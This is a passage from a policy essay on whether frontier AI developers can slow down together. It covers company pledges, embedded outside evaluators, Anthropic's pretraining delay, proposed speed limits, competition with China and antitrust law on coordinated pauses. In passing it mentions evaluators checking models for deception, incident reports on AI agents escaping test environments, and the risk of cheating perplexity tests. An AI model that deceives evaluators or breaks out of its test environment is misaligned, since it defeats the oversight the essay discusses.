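Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do nothing about dangers that arise inside a company.

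IBTimes Australia also counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the essay's supporters. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's delay of its Muse model. One company had therefore made a promise and a second had matched it, while the others had only given opinions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought in more companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary document, which has no legal force. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge on outside auditors as a commitment to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these promises limits how fast a company can develop AI.

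### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access, but on very different terms. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes it. OpenAI's followed a month later, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the details.

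| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is inside | Six people from METR | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Material for an agreed question, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| What they can publish | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | It varies. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

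Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which assesses biological dangers, does narrower work and needs permission to publish.

Several safety researchers say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

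The criticism seems right. As Mowshowitz points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described. That check also matters most to rivals. Assessing whether a model is deceptive may make OpenAI safer, but Anthropic can't safely slow down in return without knowing whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

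Fudenberg and Koh suggested that evaluators could expose secret racing sooner, but even METR's closer access might not be enough. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research, so a company is especially likely to hide the facts its rivals would want to know.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

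### Did anyone go more slowly?

New models kept coming out for at least two months after the September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, all three of the largest American laboratories released flagship models in November, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. But companies had done most of the work on these models before the essay came out. If they slowed training in the autumn, the slowdown might not affect releases until 2027.

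There is some evidence of slower training at Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It had also paused some new releases until it could better detect misuse.

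Anthropic used part of the delay to do more safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related jobs, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay will probably set progress back by less than six weeks. Epoch's index usually rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, slightly less than the gap between Astra and Fable in September.

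Outsiders can't confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew about the November start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to begin. But Tech Trenches also found the delay in the company's October stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, which makes the delay more believable than a promise in an essay.

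METR's assessment gives a reason to doubt that AI progress as a whole has slowed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and much of this growth came before anyone promised to slow down. Still, a six-week delay is worth much less if AI progresses twice as fast in the remaining weeks.

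### Two proposals for a speed limit

Amodei no longer expects voluntary promises to be enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him arguing that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that people have time to study the more capable model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, with an exception for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety work.

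Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these limits as an agreement the AI laboratories would make among themselves. Much as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but it would stop at a level agreed in advance instead of after a failed test.

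OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know everything a model can do. But they would have to use the same text and units to compare results, and a company could cheat by training its model on the test text.

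According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It also published commercially sensitive data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which is more useful to rivals than an endorsement.

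The next day, Altman told an Amazon conference that he expected AI progress to accelerate again in 2027 (ETV Bharat, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). He may sincerely want limits that bind everyone and still expect to race until they exist, but a rival who heard both statements would have little reason to slow down first.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

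The most common objection is that Chinese developers would keep going. How serious this is depends partly on how far behind they are. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at four months, but this is only a rough guide to how far behind Chinese developers are, since not all open-weight models are Chinese.

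A six-week delay would use up about 12% of a one-year lead, 23% of a six-month lead or 35% of a four-month lead. Repeated delays would matter more. If American companies waited 90 days after each generation of models, and each wait delayed the next generation by the same amount, a six-month lead over Chinese companies that never waited would last only two generations. With 60-day waits, a one-year lead would last six. The real loss should be smaller, because companies could carry on with other research while they waited.

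Amodei proposes slowing down while making it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these policies added three months to the American lead, companies could spend three months on safety without losing any of their current lead. A follower also gains less from copying once it has caught up, because there is no more advanced model to copy.

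A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take more care, as the winner does in the 2013 race model. American companies that never give up any of their lead for safety, for fear of losing it, do not get this benefit. Companies can reasonably disagree about how much to give up, since one that waits until a rival catches up may have to cut its precautions.

Getting China to slow down too is harder. In June 2026, Amodei told leaders at the G7 summit that cooperation on frontier model access and chip trade should exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By September he wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip restrictions. Chinese leaders may well doubt the motives of a country that proposes a joint slowdown while trying to hold them back.

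The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that research into verification won't solve this problem, because the real obstacle is getting rival states to commit to an institution that could check on them. It also argues that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

The two governments took a small step during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel might stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but neither government can use it to check how fast the other country's developers are moving.

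## Does competition law let rivals slow down together?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. If AI developers agreed with one another to slow down, the government could take them to court, and so could customers who had to wait for better products.

Competition law is designed to keep competitors in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Two shops would both earn more if they agreed to charge high prices, but their customers are better off when neither shop can rely on the other to do so. A race to AGI may be different, because the public might gain if developers could rely on one another to slow down. American law makes no general exception for such cases.

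### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. As Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), courts mostly use two tests. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it.

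A good motive probably won't save the kind of agreement that courts condemn outright. Safety may not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. An expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits against lost competition. Developers might therefore do better to argue that slowing down improves what customers can buy, for instance because people buy more AI once they trust it.

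Courts sometimes decline to condemn an output limit outright because they have little experience with that kind of agreement or because the product couldn't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court declined to do so in 1984 in a case against the association that runs American college sport, since teams can't play without agreed rules. It still found the association's limits on televised football illegal. AI companies would have a weaker case, because each can build and sell models without an agreement with the others.

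### Three possible agreements

Suppose the leading developers are considering three agreements: to tell one another when a model behaves dangerously, to run a common test before each release, and not to train a larger model for six months.

| Agreement | How a court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanging reports of dangerous behaviour | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Revealing prices or release dates |
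| Running a common test | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Using the test to keep out smaller rivals, or promising to hold back models that fail |
| Not training a larger model for six months | It might condemn the agreement outright | Leaving the end date open, or having no specific danger to investigate |

A useful incident report describes what a model did and how its developer noticed. It doesn't have to include the model's release date, although a rival that learns about an unreleased model may be able to guess it. An outside organisation could remove details that reveal the date before passing the report on.

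Many industries use shared tests, but these give power to whoever designs them. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Expensive tests also burden smaller companies more. A $20 million test takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

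The six-month pause is legally much riskier because it delays every company's next model at once, so customers can't turn to a faster rival. Holland & Knight note that a court would treat companies very differently if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. Companies that agree to a pause can't use that defence, because if each could restart whenever it liked, none could count on the others to wait.

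Felstead applied the law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. If companies stop under public pressure without agreeing to, they run little legal risk, but signing an agreement is considerably riskier. Hiring the same auditor might help them argue for the rule of reason, because an outsider would be applying an objective test, but one company's failure on that test would still restrict what another could produce. If a law requires them all to pause, obeying it doesn't break antitrust law.

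OpenAI's assist clause might also raise competition law problems. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but if it agrees with a rival to stop and help, Felstead thinks a court might see this as an agreement between competitors to reduce output.

Rivals may be able to slow down together without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a slow pace by watching each other and being ready to race again. American courts have held that companies don't break section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by adjusting to one another's behavior. The legal risk arises when racing companies talk to each other to decide when and how to slow down.

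### Existing protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use the rule of reason for joint research ventures and standards organisations. A group that notifies the government can also limit any damages to the harm it caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

The act covers testing and the exchange of research information, so it could protect incident reports and common tests if the companies signed a contract. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of products. Felstead therefore thinks it may not cover a pause, and suggests amending it to allow pauses with a specific safety trigger and a time limit.

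Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter four weeks later. A letter may influence a judge, but it doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

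In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress went further in 2015 and passed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about these threats. The policy statement helps most with incident reports, because a description of how AI agents escaped from a test is quite similar to a description of a new computer virus. It doesn't necessarily cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

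Until December 2024, the two agencies also had guidelines that presumed some cooperation to be lawful. Partners qualified if together they had no more than 20% of the market, or, for research, if at least three independent efforts remained that could replace theirs. If five companies led the field, two could do research together because three rivals would remain, but a pause by all five would leave none. The guidelines were therefore most lenient towards agreements that left out much of the industry, which would do the least to end a race.

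The agencies began asking for advice on new guidelines in February 2026 and had issued none by July, according to AI Central. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, asks them to presume that companies may exchange information that is old enough, combined across companies and not strategic. That presumption would suit industry statistics better than incident reports, which must be prompt and specific to be of much use.

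European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation encourages joint research, but companies that agreed to stop some research would probably have to rely on the treaty's general conditions. An American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe.

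### The debate over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, such as "waivers of antitrust restrictions". He has also asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let companies discuss a pause but might not let them carry one out. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

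FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected that companies might be using safety to keep competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said in September. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation. He referred to the 2014 statement and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

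Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, wrote that "there’s no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that those laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and that companies "do not need to coordinate" to sell safe products.

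Woodward and Kanter are probably right about incident reports and common tests. But Kanter's claim that companies don't need to coordinate assumes that a careful company can keep up with careless rivals, or can fall behind them without serious harm. Much of the work on AI races questions that assumption.

Most contributors to the Chamber of Commerce exchange, published on 17 November, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the big developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. At least one accepted that explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and didn't attach names to their answers, so the exchange is more useful for its arguments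 than as a measure of expert opinion.

It isn't clear how much antitrust law holds companies back. An article in Just Security calls fear of antitrust law "a central factor" deterring AI developers from working together on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Without a new antitrust exemption, they have already tested one another's models and shared warnings about copying.

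Regulators have noticed the sharing, though. In April, Semafor asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, about the companies' joint work against Chinese copying (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He declined to discuss the case but said "it’s certainly something that we monitor". That might well lead a cautious company lawyer to advise against an agreement that went further.

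### What Congress and the Justice Department have done

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The bill would let companies coordinate a delay or limit on training AI because of a defined security risk. They would first have to describe the risk and the proposed limit in writing to the head of the Antitrust Division.

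The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it qualified. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would also let courts stop conduct that harmed competition or made AI security worse. The six-month pause might qualify if the companies tied it to a particular danger, such as agents that can break out of their test environments, but a general wish to slow down probably wouldn't be enough.

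Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, and had secured a narrow one earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

If Congress doesn't pass the Schiff–Banks bill before new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. That may make them reluctant to do those companies a favour, even though one of the bill's two Senate sponsors is a Democrat.

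The Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December about how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance does not address whether competition law lets rivals slow down together.

### Is pacing a cartel?

The American Conservative argues that slowing down together would turn the leading companies into a cartel. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and an agreement would let them spend less without fear of falling behind. Suppose five developers each plan to spend $10 billion on larger training runs over the next six months, mainly because the others will. A joint pause would let each put off the spending and keep its place. A pause could both reduce danger and protect profits, so an outsider can't tell from the pause alone why a company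 wants it.

The magazine also compares Amodei's plan for outside checks with the American railways' campaign for published prices. Railways that were keeping prices high together wanted them published because this exposed any railway that secretly offered a discount. The comparison is uncomfortable for supporters of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh found that cooperation lasts longer when firms can quickly detect cheating, and the same is true of a cartel.

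However, a pause would differ from ordinary price-fixing if AGI is as dangerous as the companies say. A cartel normally restricts output more than the public would want, but companies that count only their own losses in a disaster may agree to slow down less than the public would want. If the danger is slight, a pause mostly delays useful products, and the critics who call it a cartel are right. People who disagree about whether a pause is a cartel may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AGI is.

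The American Conservative also says that regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Most start-ups would probably fall below both thresholds. The criticism still has some force, because a well-funded newcomer, the kind most likely to challenge the leaders, could spend $1 billion on research before it had many customers.

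A pause's effect on competition depends largely on who has to stop. If every developer stopped where it was, the leaders would keep their lead, as smaller companies fear. If the agreement banned only models larger than today's largest, smaller developers could keep training until they caught up. A company six months behind might draw level during a six-month pause. This would answer much of the charge that the pause is a cartel, but it would also give the leaders less reason to agree and leave more developers close together at the front.

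### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Regulators can't easily judge motives, but they can ask for terms that a cartel would dislike. Each of these terms also burdens companies that sincerely want to reduce danger.

| Safeguard | How it hinders a cartel | What it costs a real safety agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government supervision | Officials can end an agreement that mainly protects profits | Approval may come too late, or depend on politics |
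| Open membership on equal terms | The leaders can't reserve the benefits for themselves | There are more companies to check |
| Narrow scope | Companies still compete on prices and existing products | Companies may move to other dangerous work that the agreement doesn't cover |
| A fixed end date | Members have to justify any extension | The safety work may take longer |
| An independent auditor | Companies don't have to see one another's plans | Everyone has to trust the auditor |

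AI Central describes an existing project with closed membership, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Its members search important computer systems for weaknesses, and only they can use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for this. AI Central cites an argument that the arrangement could break section 1. Anthropic has a good safety reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from most people, but the restriction also gives members something their competitors can't buy. Anthropic could make the arrangement easier to defend by publishing its entry requirements and admitting anyone who met them.

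With these safeguards, the six-month pause would begin only after an auditor found a particular danger, and it would apply to any developer whose next model passed a certain size. The companies could still cut prices and improve the products they already sell. The auditor would tell them only whether their rivals were complying, so no company would learn another's release date. The pause would end after six months unless the auditor showed that the danger remained.

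Even this version limits output, so the companies would still need a new exemption or a legal order to be reasonably safe from lawsuits. The arrangement would also need competent supervision. One contributor to the Chamber of Commerce exchange, who favoured business review letters, wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".
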